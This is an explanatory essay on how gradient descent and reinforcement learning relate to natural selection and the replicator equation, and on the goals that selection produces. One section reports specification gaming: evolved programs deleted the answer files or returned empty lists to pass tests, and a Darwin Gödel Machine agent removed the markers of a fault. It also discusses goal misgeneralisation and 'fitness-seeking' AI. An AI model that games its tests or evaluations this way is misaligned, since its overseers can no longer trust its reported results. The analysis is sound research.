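
Here θ̄ is the list of average trait values in a population. The force, f, lists how steeply fitness rises with each trait, and the metric, M, determines how far a given force moves the average in each direction. The bias, b, is transmission bias, and ξ is noise.

The term Mf is the selection term of the Price equation, written as a variance times a slope. For several traits, f contains the slopes, and M is the matrix of the traits' variances and covariances. Evolutionary biologists already use this multi-trait version, known as the Lande equation.

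Frank then observes that anyone who knows M, f, b and ξ can calculate the change in the average without knowing the shares of the individual variants. He concludes that the law also describes changes to a single list of parameters, as long as something else supplies the same quantities.

A single network is enough to calculate f, because as a population narrows around its average, the slope of fitness across its members approaches the gradient at that point. But the variances also shrink towards zero, so M needs another source. In gradient descent, an engineer sets M by choosing a step size, which is the same for every parameter. In Adam, a popular variant of gradient descent, M comes from the sizes of recent gradients, and the bias term adds momentum by continuing earlier movement.

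This replacement matters when a population lacks variation. Suppose fitness has a slope of 2 for one parameter and 1 for another. A population with a variance of 0.01 in the first parameter and none in the second moves by 0.02 in the first and does not move in the second. Gradient descent with a step size of 0.01 moves by 0.02 in the first and 0.01 in the second. Frank notes this difference himself. A population cannot improve by moving in a direction in which it does not vary, whereas someone who is free to choose M can.

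This restriction is severe for large networks. Thirty networks can differ from one another in at most 29 independent directions. If a program only copies and deletes them, their average can move only in those directions, even if each network has billions of parameters. Gradient descent can change every parameter at once.

### How backpropagation finds a direction

The theorems show that selection can carry out gradient descent, which doesn't imply that gradient descent is a form of selection. Similarly, a particle filter can carry out Bayes' rule by selecting among samples, but applying Bayes' rule by hand involves no selection.

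Programs usually compute the gradient by backpropagation. They run the network once and record the intermediate results. They then work backwards from the loss, using the rules of calculus to find how much a small change in each parameter would change the loss.

Suppose a network multiplies its input by its only parameter, w, and its loss is the squared error. If w is 2, the input is 3 and the correct answer is 10, the output is 6 and the loss is 16. The slope of the loss is twice the error times the input, or 2 × (−4) × 3 = −24. With a step size of 0.01, w rises to 2.24 and the loss falls to about 10.8. The program took this step without first trying any other value of w.

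Gradient descent doesn't generate or score alternative steps, and none of those alternatives leaves copies. This weakens the argument that all the possible small steps compete and that gradient descent selects the best one. By the same reasoning, solving an equation would count as selecting the answer from all possible numbers.

### Removing the variation

An experiment could distinguish gradient descent from natural selection by removing all variation. In the procedure of Whitelam and colleagues, setting the mutation size σ to zero makes every mutant identical to its parent, so the network never changes. Gradient descent from the same starting point still changes the network, because it follows a slope and doesn't need variants.

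Applying the Price equation to actual networks leads to the same conclusion. Suppose 20 identical networks train on the same examples in the same order, and each gains 5 points. The networks never differ, so the covariance between fitness and score is zero, and the whole gain is transmission bias. Frank's law puts the same gain in the term Mf, but only because it uses the step size in place of the variance among the networks.

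Training examples vary, but this does not make gradient descent a form of natural selection, because the examples are not copied more or less often according to their traits. Gradient descent can also lower the loss on a single example, where there is no variation among examples.

Selection can also continue when gradient descent stops. Suppose the score is the number of questions a network answers correctly. A tiny change to the parameters usually leaves this number unchanged, so the slope is zero almost everywhere and gradient descent has no direction in which to move the parameters. A larger mutation may still turn a wrong answer into a right one, and selection can keep it. Selection therefore depends on differences between variants, while gradient descent depends on a slope, and an experimenter can remove either one without removing the other.

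### The cost of searching at random

The two methods also need very different amounts of computation. In a large network, a random mutation is almost at right angles to the gradient. The cosine of the angle between two directions is 1 if they are the same and 0 if they are at right angles. In d dimensions, the squared cosines between the gradient and any d mutually perpendicular directions add up to 1, so a random direction has an average squared cosine of 1/d and a typical cosine of about 1/√d.

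The last column of the table follows from Whitelam and colleagues' formula for infinite β. Each trial moves the network about 0.4σ along the gradient, while the mutation is about σ√d long.

| Parameters | Typical cosine | Trials needed to advance by the length of one mutation |
|---|---|---|
| 90 | 0.11 | 24 |
| 7,489 | 0.012 | 217 |
| 4 billion | 0.000016 | About 160,000 |

These figures are optimistic because they ignore the curvature of the loss. If the loss curves upwards equally in all directions, the sideways part of a mutation usually does more harm than the forward part does good, unless the mutation is very small. The longest useful mutation is then proportional to 1/√d, and the number of trials needed to match one gradient step is proportional to d. For 4 billion parameters, that means billions of trials. Backpropagation finds the slope for every parameter using roughly as much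 computation as running the network three times.

Real language models are easier to search than this, because a large sideways movement usually lowers the score only slightly at first. This helps explain why evolution strategies can fine-tune them with so few copies.

### Is "equivalence" the right word?

Whitelam and colleagues call mutation and noisy gradient descent equivalent in the limit of small mutations. *Evolutionary Algorithms in the Light of SGD* (2023) also calls a class of evolutionary algorithms equivalent to stochastic gradient descent (SGD). SGD, the usual way to train neural networks, estimates each gradient from a small random sample of the training examples.

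A critic of Sourbut's theorem has objected that "equivalence" should mean two processes match in every respect, including their noise. In SGD, the noise comes from the choice of examples. Suppose half the examples push two parameters up by the same amount and the other half push both down by that amount. The average gradient is zero for both, but SGD always moves them together. In Sourbut's model, mutations change the two parameters independently, and selection favors neither change because neither affects fitness.

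The critic also points out that the length of the average step in Sourbut's model may depend on the slope differently than it does in plain gradient descent. Whitelam and colleagues' result partly addresses this. With finite β and small mutations, the average step is proportional to the gradient, as in plain gradient descent, but with infinite β it is not.

The most damaging objection to the theorem is that its assumptions guarantee that the gradient will appear. When mutations are tiny and equally likely in every direction, only the slope of fitness distinguishes one direction from another, so almost any search that favours better points will move along the gradient on average. The theorem is correct, but it shows little that selection and gradient descent have in common beyond favouring improvement.

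Sourbut replies that engineers use many variants of gradient descent, such as Adam, that change the length and direction of the steps. He considers his model close enough to this family for most purposes, and adds that a more realistic model of selection could also produce correlated noise. The critic answers that engineers invent these variants because the differences matter. Adam, for instance, often trains networks much faster than plain SGD.

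Who is right depends on the conclusion someone wants to draw. Looking only at the average direction would miss the drift in Hoy and colleagues' experiments, and that drift may explain why the evolution strategy made a model lose some general knowledge.

### Training as evolution, prompting as learning

In *Gradient Descent Is Not Learning, But Evolution*, the AI researcher Buckman defends the comparison on other grounds. Buckman thinks training a network is more like human evolution than like human learning, which is the usual comparison. The better match for human learning, in Buckman's view, is in-context learning, in which a trained model learns a task from the text it is given while its parameters stay fixed.

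Buckman's evidence is mostly about speed and data. A language model trains on far more text than any person reads, and evolution drew on the experience of countless ancestors. Training and evolution are both slow to take in new information and can lose old abilities. A person can learn from an explanation or a few examples, and so can a trained model when they appear in its prompt. Buckman also cites the mathematical link and adds that backpropagation calculates the same update far more efficiently.

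The analogy is useful for comparing amounts of data. A model trains on trillions of words and a young child hears tens of millions, but comparing those figures makes little sense without counting what the child inherited through evolution. This argument compares the roles of the two processes, however, and would hold just as well if gradient descent had no mathematical connection to selection.

Forgetting is weaker evidence than Buckman suggests, because models trained with GRPO kept their earlier abilities in most of the tests by Hoy and colleagues and by Abdi and colleagues. Buckman points out that large language models have more parameters than human DNA could store. The human genome has about 3 billion letters, which take up roughly 0.75 gigabytes, while 4 billion parameters at the usual 16 bits each take up 8 gigabytes. He also notes that a trained model can do far more at the start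 of a conversation than a newborn can.

Gradient descent also differs from evolution in that it directly changes the parameters that produce a network's behaviour, whereas evolution changes genes, which influence behaviour through growth and learning. In this respect, evolution is closer to a search over the settings of a training run, such as the hyperparameters in population-based training.

### What carries over from one to the other

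If mutations are small, and gradient descent and the mutation process start from the same network with the same loss, results about the path of gradient descent also hold approximately for the average path of the mutation process. Whitelam and colleagues infer that, where this correspondence holds, the two methods converge at the same rate and produce networks that generalise equally well.

An average path can be misleading if the runs separate. Suppose the loss has two equally deep valleys, at −1 and +1, and half the runs end up in each. Their average is 0, on the ridge between the valleys, where no run ended. Gradient descent starting just to the right of the ridge goes to +1. The correspondence is therefore most reliable while the runs stay close together.

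Over very long times, the two processes can even end up in different places. Gradient descent without noise stays in whichever valley it enters. With finite β, the mutation process sometimes accepts a worse network, so it eventually crosses between valleys. If β is 10 and two valleys have the same shape but one is deeper by 0.1, the process will eventually spend about 73% of its time in the deeper one.

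Arguments that use only the local slope apply to both natural selection and gradient descent. For example, both tend to move towards whatever improves the score now, even if a different route would lead to a better result later. But an argument from biology needs separate support if it relies on a rare mutant taking over, on chance spreading a harmful variant, or on a type doing better when it is rare. Each of these requires a population, and gradient descent on a fixed loss has only one network.

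## Does reinforcement learning follow the replicator equation?

Some reinforcement learning algorithms follow the replicator equation on average, but the usual form of policy gradient does not. Policy gradient methods change a network's parameters in the direction that raises expected reward, and they usually increase the probability of a rare but successful action much more slowly than the equation predicts. Even where the equation holds exactly, its "shares" are one agent's probabilities of choosing each action, and the actions don't reproduce.

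### Cross's learning rule

The first proof that reinforcement learning matches the replicator equation concerns a simple rule that John Cross proposed in 1973. An agent repeatedly chooses among the same actions, taking action i with probability xᵢ. After each choice it receives a reward r between 0 and 1. If it took action i, it raises xᵢ by αr(1 − xᵢ), where α is the step size, and lowers every other probability by a fraction αr of its value.

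Suppose the agent chooses A, B and C with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, their rewards are 0.25, 0.5 and 1, and α is 0.1. If the agent takes C, the probability of C rises from 0.2 to 0.28. It falls to 0.195 if the agent takes A and to 0.19 if the agent takes B. The average change in the probability of C is (0.2 × 0.08) − (0.5 × 0.005) − (0.3 × 0.01) = 0.0105.

In general, let uᵢ be the expected reward of action i and ū the agent's average reward. The expected change in xᵢ is

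xᵢ × αuᵢ(1 − xᵢ) − Σ xⱼ × αuⱼxᵢ

where the sum covers all the other actions. Collecting the terms gives

α xᵢ (uᵢ − ū)

This is the replicator equation with reward as fitness, multiplied by the step size. For C, it gives 0.1 × 0.2 × (1 − 0.475) = 0.0105, as before.

The agent never calculates the average reward. Taking A always raises the probability of A, even though A has the lowest reward. That probability still falls on average, because the agent takes B or C half the time, and those choices lower it by more than taking A raises it.

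Börgers and Sarin (1997), in *Learning Through Reinforcement and Replicator Dynamics*, proved that a reinforcement learning model converges to the replicator equation as time becomes continuous. They called the result a "non-biological interpretation of evolutionary game theory". Bloembergen and colleagues simulated pairs of Cross learners in three simple games with a step size of 0.001, and their learning paths followed the equation closely.

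### Why the match can fail in the long run

Over a fixed period, the learner matches the equation more closely as its steps shrink. In *Mutation-bias learning*, Bauer, West and colleagues (2026) prove for a modified version of Cross's rule that the chance of the learner ending up more than a given distance from the equation's solution after any fixed length of time goes to zero as the step size does. Time here means the number of choices multiplied by the step size, so ten units take 100 choices at a step size of 0.1 and 10,000 at 0.001. Luck averages out better with smaller steps because the same period contains more choices.

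This result does not cover an agent that keeps learning forever with a fixed step size. Suppose a good action earns 1, a mediocre one earns 0.5, and the agent starts with a 1% chance of taking the good one. Under the replicator equation, the good action takes over. But with a step size of 0.1, each mediocre choice lowers the good action's probability by 5% of its current value, and the chance that the agent never tries the good action is about 82%. With a step size of 0.001, that chance is about two in a billion.

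Cross learning also has an equivalent of drift. If two actions both earn a reward of 1, the replicator equation predicts no change, but each choice moves the probability x of the first action at random, with variance α²x(1 − x). A Wright-Fisher population of 1/α² members has the same variance in each generation, so a step size of 0.1 corresponds to a population of 100, and 0.001 to a population of a million. Eventually, the agent settles on one of the two actions by chance.

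### Ordinary policy gradient has an extra factor

A neural network that chooses among actions usually produces a number for each one, called a logit. The softmax function turns the logits yᵢ into probabilities:

xᵢ = exp(yᵢ) / Σ exp(yⱼ)

Ordinary policy gradient moves each logit according to its effect on the average reward. Differentiating the average reward gives

dyᵢ/dt = xᵢ (uᵢ − ū)

The replicator equation requires the share xᵢ to grow at the relative rate uᵢ − ū. Since a logit is the logarithm of a probability plus a constant shared by all the actions, the logits would have to follow

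dyᵢ/dt = uᵢ − ū

Ordinary policy gradient therefore multiplies each logit's change by the action's probability. *Neural Replicator Dynamics* (Hennes, Morrill and colleagues, 2019) identified this factor as a cause of slow learning. *Evolution of Societies via Reinforcement Learning* (2024) derives the same formula for symmetric games. *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies* (Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues, 2026) points out that the formula closely resembles the replicator equation but is not identical to it.

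The factor appears because the logit of a rare action has little effect on the average reward. Raising an action's probability from 1% to 1.1% changes the agent's behaviour in only one case in a thousand. The natural gradient corrects for this because it measures an update by how much the output distribution changes. When each action has its own logit, the update multiplies each probability by exp(ηuᵢ), where η is the step size, and rescales the results to add up to one. This is the discrete replicator equation with a fitness of exp(ηuᵢ). *Why Policy Gradient Algorithms Work for Undiscounted Total-Reward MDPs* (2025) gives the same form for tasks with several steps, with the expected total reward after an action in place of uᵢ.

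### How long a rare action takes to spread

Suppose an agent chooses between two actions, with rewards of 1 and 0, and starts with a 0.01 probability of taking the better one. Under the replicator equation, that probability x grows at the rate x(1 − x), so the odds x/(1 − x) grow exponentially. The odds start at 1 to 99 and reach 1 to 1 at time ln 99, or about 4.6.

Under ordinary policy gradient, the better action's logit rises at the rate x(1 − x) and the other falls at the same rate. The probability then changes at the rate

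dx/dt = 2x²(1 − x)²

It reaches 0.5 at time 54. The table also includes GRPO, which samples a group of answers to each question. In its original form, GRPO divides each answer's advantage over the group average by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, which partly offsets the extra factor. The GRPO times in the table assume large groups.

| Starting probability | Replicator equation | Ordinary policy gradient | Policy gradient with GRPO's scaling |
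|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 4.6 | 54 | 9.8 |
| 0.001 | 6.9 | 506 | 32 |

Larger steps would shorten any of these times, so comparing rows is more informative than comparing columns. Making the action ten times rarer adds 2.3 units of time under the replicator equation but multiplies the time under ordinary policy gradient by more than nine. Under policy gradient, a good behaviour that a model shows once in a thousand attempts may therefore hardly become more common before training ends, even if it earns the full reward every time.

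The same applies to removing bad behaviour. If the action with no reward has a probability of 1%, reducing this to 0.1% takes another 2.3 units of time under the replicator equation and about 452 under ordinary policy gradient. Ordinary policy gradient can therefore take a very long time to make a rare fault much rarer.

With three or more actions, ordinary policy gradient can lower the probability of a rare action even though it has the highest reward. For example, if the rewards are 0.9, 1 and 0, and the probabilities are 0.60, 0.01 and 0.39, the second action initially loses probability because the logit of the common first action rises much faster. Under the replicator equation, the second action would gain probability from the start. Barzdukas and colleagues show that ordinary policy gradient also eventually leaves only the actions with the highest reward, but a real training run may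 stop long before that.

### What happens to equally good actions

If two actions earn the same reward, the replicator equation keeps the ratio between their probabilities constant. Barzdukas and colleagues prove that ordinary policy gradient instead favours whichever action was more likely at the start. They study whole patterns of behaviour in a language model, but the mathematics is the same for single actions.

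Suppose two actions each earn a reward of 1 and start at probabilities of 20% and 10%, while a third earns nothing and starts at 70%. Under the replicator equation, the first two keep their two-to-one ratio, so they are at about 65% and 33% when the third has fallen to about 2%. Under ordinary policy gradient, they are at 90% and 8% by that point. Both earn the same reward, so the first ends up far ahead only because the model was more likely to choose it before training.

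Ahmadi, Parthasarathi and Cui (2026), in *Beyond Mode-Seeking RL*, describe a related problem in diffusion language models, which write text by filling in a masked version over many steps. Several sequences of steps can lead to the same answer, and the reward depends only on the answer. A sequence that happens to come up more often early in training gets more positive updates, which make it come up even more often. Ahmadi and colleagues call this "trajectory locking".

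Their remedy trains the model towards a target distribution in which each sequence's probability is proportional to its probability under the original model times exp(βr), where r is the reward and β sets its strength. If the rewards are fixed, the replicator equation would reach exactly this distribution from the original model after a time β. The target keeps the original probability ratios between equally rewarded sequences. In tests on mathematics and programming, the remedy was the only training method they evaluated directly that beat the original model on every benchmark at both answer lengths.

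### The cost of removing the extra factor

The replicator equation describes an average over all the actions, but an agent usually observes a reward only for the action it took. If it takes an action 1% of the time, each update for that action must be about 100 times as large to match the replicator equation on average. *Interpolating Between Softmax Policy Gradient and Neural Replicator Dynamics* (Morrill, Bowling and colleagues, 2022) shows that this correction cancels out in ordinary policy gradient but remains in methods based on the replicator equation, so those methods have higher variance.

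In the example with rewards of 1 and 0, suppose the agent tries the rare action once, with a step size of 0.1. The corrected update raises the action's logit by 0.1 × 100 = 10, and its probability jumps from 1% to over 99%. If the reward was a fluke, the agent would then choose a poor action almost every time. With a step size of 0.01, the probability rises only to 2.7%. The extra factor in ordinary policy gradient prevents such large jumps, which is partly why learning is slow but has some benefit when rewards are noisy.

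### When several agents learn at once

In a game, an action's reward depends on what the other players do, and their policies change as they learn. In matching pennies, for example, two players each show heads or tails. The first gets 1 if the coins match, and the second gets 1 if they differ. The only Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies from which neither player can gain by changing alone, is for both to choose heads or tails with equal probability.

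Let x and y be the probabilities that the first and second players show heads. The replicator equations are

dx/dt = x(1 − x)(2y − 1)

dy/dt = y(1 − y)(1 − 2x)

These equations keep x(1 − x)y(1 − y) constant, so the players circle the equilibrium without approaching it. If they start with x at 0.8 and y at 0.5, each probability swings between 0.2 and 0.8 forever, with an average over time of 0.5.

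A single learner with fixed rewards keeps increasing its average reward, so it cannot return to its starting point. In matching pennies, the two players' rewards always add up to 1, so the players have no shared quantity to increase. *Momentum Accelerates Evolutionary Dynamics* (2020) states more generally that the replicator equation follows a gradient only in special cases.

Two Cross learners leave the circle because their random choices push them off it and nothing brings them back. Bauer and colleagues say that Cross learning is fundamentally unable to learn an equilibrium in which players mix their actions. Cross learning is the clearest case of a learner that matches the replicator equation over short periods but departs from it in the long run.

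Learning can be even less predictable in games where the situation changes between rounds. *Deterministic limit of temporal difference reinforcement learning for stochastic games* (Barfuss, Donges and Kurths, 2019) derived equations for three standard learning algorithms, assuming that each agent gathers unlimited experience before every update. The policies settled down, cycled or became chaotic, depending on the game and the settings. *Dynamics of Multi-Agent Actor-Critic Learning in Stochastic Games* (Geng, Barfuss and colleagues, 2026) studied agents that learn both a policy and an estimate of how good each situation is. In a version of matching pennies with two situations, the policies went from regular cycles to chaos as the agents gave more weight to future rewards.

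Geng and colleagues obtain a replicator equation for these agents, although the agents' policies use softmax. They average each action's update over only the occasions when the agent took that action, so a rare action gets as large an update as a common one. Averaging over all the agent's experience would bring back the extra factor.

### Q-learning and its mutation term

Q-learning keeps an estimate of each action's value and turns the estimates into probabilities with softmax. A setting called the temperature, τ, controls how often the agent takes actions that look worse. Bloembergen and colleagues report an equation that Karl Tuyls and others derived for games with a single situation:

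dxᵢ/dt = (α/τ) xᵢ (uᵢ − ū) − α xᵢ (ln xᵢ − Σ xⱼ ln xⱼ)

The first part is the replicator equation, and the second pushes the probabilities towards equality. Tuyls and colleagues called the second part mutation because it keeps alternatives available. With two actions, rewards of 1 and 0, and a temperature of 0.2, the probability of the better action settles at 99.3% instead of 100%.

The name "mutation" is somewhat misleading for the second part of the Q-learning equation, which changes the proportions of existing actions without creating new ones. An action with a probability of exactly zero stays at zero, because both parts of the equation are multiplied by that probability. In the replicator-mutator equation, by contrast, mutation can produce a type that the population does not contain. The difference rarely matters in practice, because softmax never gives a probability of exactly zero.

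In practice, Q-learning also departs from the replicator equation, because it updates only the estimate for the action the agent just took. A variant called frequency-adjusted Q-learning divides each update by that action's probability, the same correction used for sampled policy gradients.

Bauer and colleagues instead added a mutation term to Cross learning. Each choice also moves every action's probability slightly towards its value in a fixed mixture of all the actions, so even an action with zero probability would become possible again. They proved that this rule follows a replicator-mutator equation over finite times. They also proved that, in a class of games including those where one player's gain is the other's loss, the rule repeatedly comes as close to the equilibrium as desired if the mutation rate and step size are small enough.

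They compared the rule with three more complicated learners on versions of rock-paper-scissors with 3, 5 and 9 actions. All four learned the 3-action game. With 5 actions, frequency-adjusted Q-learning failed on some runs, and with 9 actions only the simple rule worked reliably. The other three might have worked with different settings. In matching pennies, the simple rule was the slowest of the four, needing about 500,000 steps. All four failed in a three-player version of matching pennies. The replicator-mutator equation predicts this failure for the simple rule, because that game's equilibrium is unstable when mutation is weak.

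### Neural Replicator Dynamics

Hennes and colleagues, most of them at DeepMind, designed Neural Replicator Dynamics (NeuRD), a policy gradient method without the extra factor. Ordinary policy gradient computes how a change in the network's parameters would alter the action probabilities. NeuRD instead computes the effect on the logits, and moves each logit by the action's advantage over the average. This requires changing one line of code.

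They illustrated the problem with a version of matching pennies in which the opponent shows heads for the first 40% of the rounds and tails for the rest. The learner can also forfeit a round, which always loses. By the time the opponent switches, the learner rarely plays tails, so ordinary policy gradient raises the logit for tails slowly. The learner's shortfall compared with the best fixed action grew in proportion to the length of the game. With Hedge, an older algorithm that has the same update as NeuRD in this setting, the shortfall stayed constant.

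The cleanest experiment used Leduc poker, a small poker game with six cards, and stored a separate logit for each action in each situation. It compared two versions of the learning rule that differed only in whether they multiplied an action's update by its probability, so this factor must have caused any gap in their results. The version without the factor came closer to a Nash equilibrium and did so faster.

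Hennes and colleagues then trained neural networks on Kuhn poker, Leduc poker and the card game Goofspiel, and reversed the sign of the rewards at intervals, so that the best actions became the worst. Across 40 random starting networks, NeuRD learned faster than ordinary policy gradient in all three games and ended closer to equilibrium. The games were small, with 12 to 2,124 distinct situations for the players.

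In a neural network, NeuRD follows the replicator equation only approximately, because changing the parameters to raise a logit in one situation also shifts logits in others. The equation does not include this effect. Hennes and colleagues prove that the method applies the natural gradient only at the final softmax step and the ordinary gradient everywhere else.

### Regularised dynamics and DeepNash

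NeuRD inherits the cycles of the replicator equation. In two-player games where one player's gain is the other's loss, the average of its policies over training approaches an equilibrium, but its latest policy may not. Averaging neural networks over a whole training run is awkward, so Hennes and colleagues added a penalty to the method. Julien Perolat and others had shown that this penalty would make the latest policy converge.

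The penalty subtracts τ ln xᵢ from an action's reward relative to the others, so an action earns less as it becomes more common. This is a form of frequency-dependent fitness. In matching pennies with τ = 0.1, a small swing around the equilibrium shrinks to about 28% of its previous size with each cycle.

In most games the penalty also moves the resting point away from the true equilibrium. In 2022, Perolat and colleagues at DeepMind dealt with this in DeepNash, a system that learned the board game Stratego, in which players hide the identity of their pieces. DeepNash's penalty depended on how far the policy was from a reference policy. The system trained with NeuRD until it approached the resting point, made the result the new reference and started again. Each repetition brought the resting point closer to an equilibrium. DeepNash learned by playing against itself and reached the top three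 on Gravon, an online Stratego platform.

Geng and colleagues later studied the same kind of penalty in games with changing situations. They found that it removed the chaos in their version of matching pennies. In a prisoner's dilemma with two situations, it led to cooperation from a wider range of starting points.

These stabilising effects do not require the replicator equation. *Learning in games via reinforcement and regularization* (Mertikopoulos and Sandholm, 2016) extends several properties of the equation to a broad class of learners that maximise their accumulated rewards minus some penalty. For example, these learners eliminate any strategy that is always worse than another, so an agent that drops bad strategies is not necessarily following the replicator equation.

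### What is the population?

Researchers discovered that biological populations obey the replicator equation, at least approximately. NeuRD's designers chose the equation and wrote a program to implement it, so the equation predicts what their update does, as expected.

Bloembergen and colleagues match an agent to a population by treating units of probability as individuals. An agent that chooses heads with probability 0.6 corresponds to a population in which 60% of the members are of type "heads". But the agent stores only the number 0.6 or a logit, not 60 copies of heads that could each reproduce or die.

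A real population could behave like a Cross learner. Suppose an urn contains a million balls, each marked with an action. In each round, someone draws a ball, takes the action on it, and receives a reward r. They then replace a random fraction αr of the balls with copies of the one they drew. The proportions in the urn change almost exactly as the probabilities in Cross's rule do, including the effects of chance. The urn works by selection, because balls are copied, but the Cross learner reaches the same result by adjusting a short list of numbers.

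The population can also consist of whole agents. *Evolution of Societies via Reinforcement Learning* studies large groups in which each individual learns by policy gradient, and distinguishes this from treating one agent's policy as a population. But learners that only adjust their own policies do not copy one another. Selection among agents requires a further step, such as overwriting poorly performing networks with copies of better ones, as population-based training does.

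### Applying the four checks

The first check is whether several variants exist. An agent has several possible actions, but these are options from which it takes only one at a time. The second check is whether variants are copied with inheritance, and every algorithm in this section fails it. A reward changes how likely the agent is to repeat an action, but the later action is a new choice by the same policy, not an offspring of the earlier one. The third check is whether a trait causes differences in copying. An action's effects cause differences in reward, and so in how often the agent repeats the action, but nothing is copied.

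The algorithms differ on the fourth check, which is whether changing an action's reward, its starting probability or the step size has the effect the replicator equation predicts. For example, the equation predicts that starting the good action at a probability of 0.1% instead of 1% delays learning by 2.3 units of time. A learner that follows the natural gradient shows this delay, while ordinary policy gradient is delayed by 452 units.

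The table shows how closely each algorithm matches the replicator equation, using Garrido-Merchán's scale (identity, exact theorem or analogy). Where a theorem holds only in a limit, it gives the limit.

| Algorithm | Relation to the replicator equation | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| Natural policy gradient or NeuRD, with a separate logit for each action and all rewards known | The same update as the discrete equation | Identity |
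| Cross learning | The same expected change, but luck can dominate in the long run | Theorem, for small steps over finite times |
| Cross learning with mutation | Follows a replicator-mutator equation | Theorem, for small steps over finite times |
| NeuRD in a neural network | The same at the output, but situations share parameters | Analogy, often a close one |
| Frequency-adjusted Q-learning | Resembles the equation with an added penalty, but Bauer and colleagues found no rigorous proof | Analogy |
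| Ordinary softmax policy gradient | An extra factor slows down rare actions | Analogy |

For the first three, results from evolutionary game theory carry over to the learner within the stated limits. For ordinary policy gradient, the conclusion that a better action eventually wins when rewards are fixed still holds, but predictions about how fast it wins or which of several equally good actions remains may not.

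## What goals does selection over generations produce?

Selection over generations produces systems that behave as if they were trying to score well in the environment where selection took place. Because parents are selected for their results, and very different inner workings can produce the same results, selection does not determine what those systems want, or whether they want anything.

### As-if goals and represented goals

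Biologists often describe organisms as agents with goals. They might say that a plant grows tall to reach the light, although nothing in the plant represents the light or plans a route to it. Reaching the light is an as-if goal, which summarises what the plant's behaviour achieves. A person who walks to a shop for bread has a represented goal, because something in their brain encodes the bread and guides their route, including to another shop if the first is shut.

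In *Agents and Goals in Evolution* (2018), the philosopher Samir Okasha distinguishes treating an evolved organism as an agent from treating natural selection itself as an agent that picks the best variants. He thinks it is reasonable to treat an organism as an agent if it has "unity of purpose", meaning that its traits evolved to serve a single overall goal. A gene that spreads at the expense of the rest of the body breaks this condition. Population-based training usually satisfies it because the program copies or overwrites each network as a whole.

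As-if goals are easy to find. After enough rounds of the genetic algorithm described earlier, the strings look as if they were trying to contain as many ones as possible, even though a string of bits does nothing. Evidence for a represented goal has to come from inside the system. One would have to find the part that encodes the goal, change it, and see whether the system pursues the new goal as skillfully as it pursued the old one. For example, if someone persuades the shopper to buy stamps instead of bread, the shopper walks to the post office just as competently.

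### Achieving X without wanting X

Selecting systems that achieve X may produce systems with a different goal, because all goals that lead to X are equally fit in the environment where selection happens.

Suppose simulated foragers live in a wood where red berries are the only food. One per cent have the goal of getting energy, and the rest have the goal of eating red things. They all eat the same berries and leave two offspring each, so the shares stay constant under the replicator equation. The covariance between fitness and type of goal in the Price equation is zero, so only chance and mutation can change the shares.

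Suppose someone scatters red beads in the wood. The foragers that want red things waste half their time on beads and leave one offspring each, while the energy-seekers still leave two. The ratio of energy-seekers to other foragers doubles every generation, so energy-seekers are the majority after seven. Selection can therefore favour one goal over another only in an environment where the two lead to different behaviour. If selection had stopped before the beads appeared, 99% of the foragers would chase beads and nothing would correct them. An AI system is in this position if its developer stops training it and releases it into new situations.

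By this argument, selection alone does not determine the goal, but systems could still often want X. Which of several equally fit goals evolves depends on other factors, such as how often mutation produces each one. Some goals may also require more learning, which can reduce fitness. A forager that wants energy has to learn which things contain it, while one that wants red things only has to see colours. If the extra learning reduced a forager's number of offspring by 1%, wanting red things would spread even without chance. On the other hand, if the environment varies enough, every simple substitute for X fails somewhere, and a system that represents X itself may do best. Another goal that can be equally fit is doing well by the selection criteria, whatever they are. An AI with this goal is called a fitness-seeker.

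### Meeting the score and missing the intent

Researchers who evolve programs and simulated creatures report many cases in which selection raised the score in a way nobody wanted. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects 32 accounts of surprising results from this work, including several such cases.

In 1994, the computer scientist Karl Sims evolved simulated creatures made of connected blocks. He wanted them to walk, so he measured each creature's fitness as its average speed over the ground during ten simulated seconds. Selection produced tall, rigid creatures that moved fast for a short time by falling over, and some added a somersault. Sims removed this advantage by letting each creature topple and settle before scoring began.

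GenProg, a system that repairs faulty programs by evolving them, scores each candidate by the number of tests it passes. Researchers gave it a faulty sorting program and tests that checked whether the output was in order. It evolved a program that always returned an empty list, which the tests counted as sorted. In another experiment, the tests compared each program's output with correct answers stored in files. One candidate deleted the files, and every candidate then received a perfect score, so the one that deleted them had no advantage over the rest.

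In the third case, Kai Ellefsen, Jean-Baptiste Mouret and Jeff Clune evolved neural networks that were supposed to learn during their lifetimes which foods were poisonous. The researchers changed the poisonous foods at random in each generation so that a network couldn't inherit the answer. Some networks scored well with almost no connections, and ignored most of their sensory input. The researchers had always alternated food and poison, so a network only had to do the opposite of what had just been right. Once they randomised the order, this strategy stopped working, since a network that alternates would be right only half the time.

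This experiment is a real case of the forager example. Tracking which foods were safe led to the same meals as alternating between eating and refusing, until the order changed. Selection therefore could not favor the network that learned, and mutation could probably produce one with almost no connections much more easily.

None of these systems needed to represent a goal. A tower that falls over has no goal of going fast, and a program that returns an empty list has no goal of passing tests. The same may be true of the Darwin Gödel Machine's agent that removed the markers of a fault, although a language model wrote that change and could read what it was for.

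The collection can't show how often selection goes wrong in this way, because its organisers chose the stories from 90 submissions for being surprising. But Lehman and colleagues think a gap between the intended and actual criteria is probably the most common reason digital evolution surprises researchers.

### Evolving the criterion that guides learning

In the cases above, researchers wrote the score and evolution produced the behaviour. Evolution can also produce the criterion by which an individual learns. The survey *Learning and evolution* explains why this would be useful. Evolution receives a single number about each life, the individual's offspring count. The individual's senses provide information constantly, but this indicates only very indirectly how well the individual is doing. Evolution may be able to turn this sensory information into a reward signal the individual generates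 for itself.

Ackley and Littman (1992), in *Interactions Between Learning and Evolution*, asked whether learning could occur with natural selection as the only feedback. Their simulated agents received no score or instruction. Each agent inherited two neural networks. One rated how good the agent's situation was and stayed fixed for life, so heredity determined what the agent treated as good. The other chose actions and learned to repeat those that improved the rating. Populations with both learning and evolution survived to the end of the simulation more often than populations with only one.

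A population can survive even if its members' inherited ratings don't match fitness, because an inherited rating affects fitness only where learning depends on it. Suppose a mutation makes agents avoid predators from birth. A second mutation that makes an agent rate the presence of a predator as good would then do little harm, because the agent rarely gets near enough to a predator to learn from the rating. Such mutations could spread by drift, and the agents would go on avoiding predators even as their inherited goals came to favour being near them.

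In 2010, Singh, Lewis and colleagues, in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, gave a formal definition of the best reward for an agent to inherit. They keep two functions apart. The fitness function F scores an agent's whole life, while the reward function r provides the signal that the agent learns from. The optimal reward function is

r\* = the r that maximises E[F(h)]

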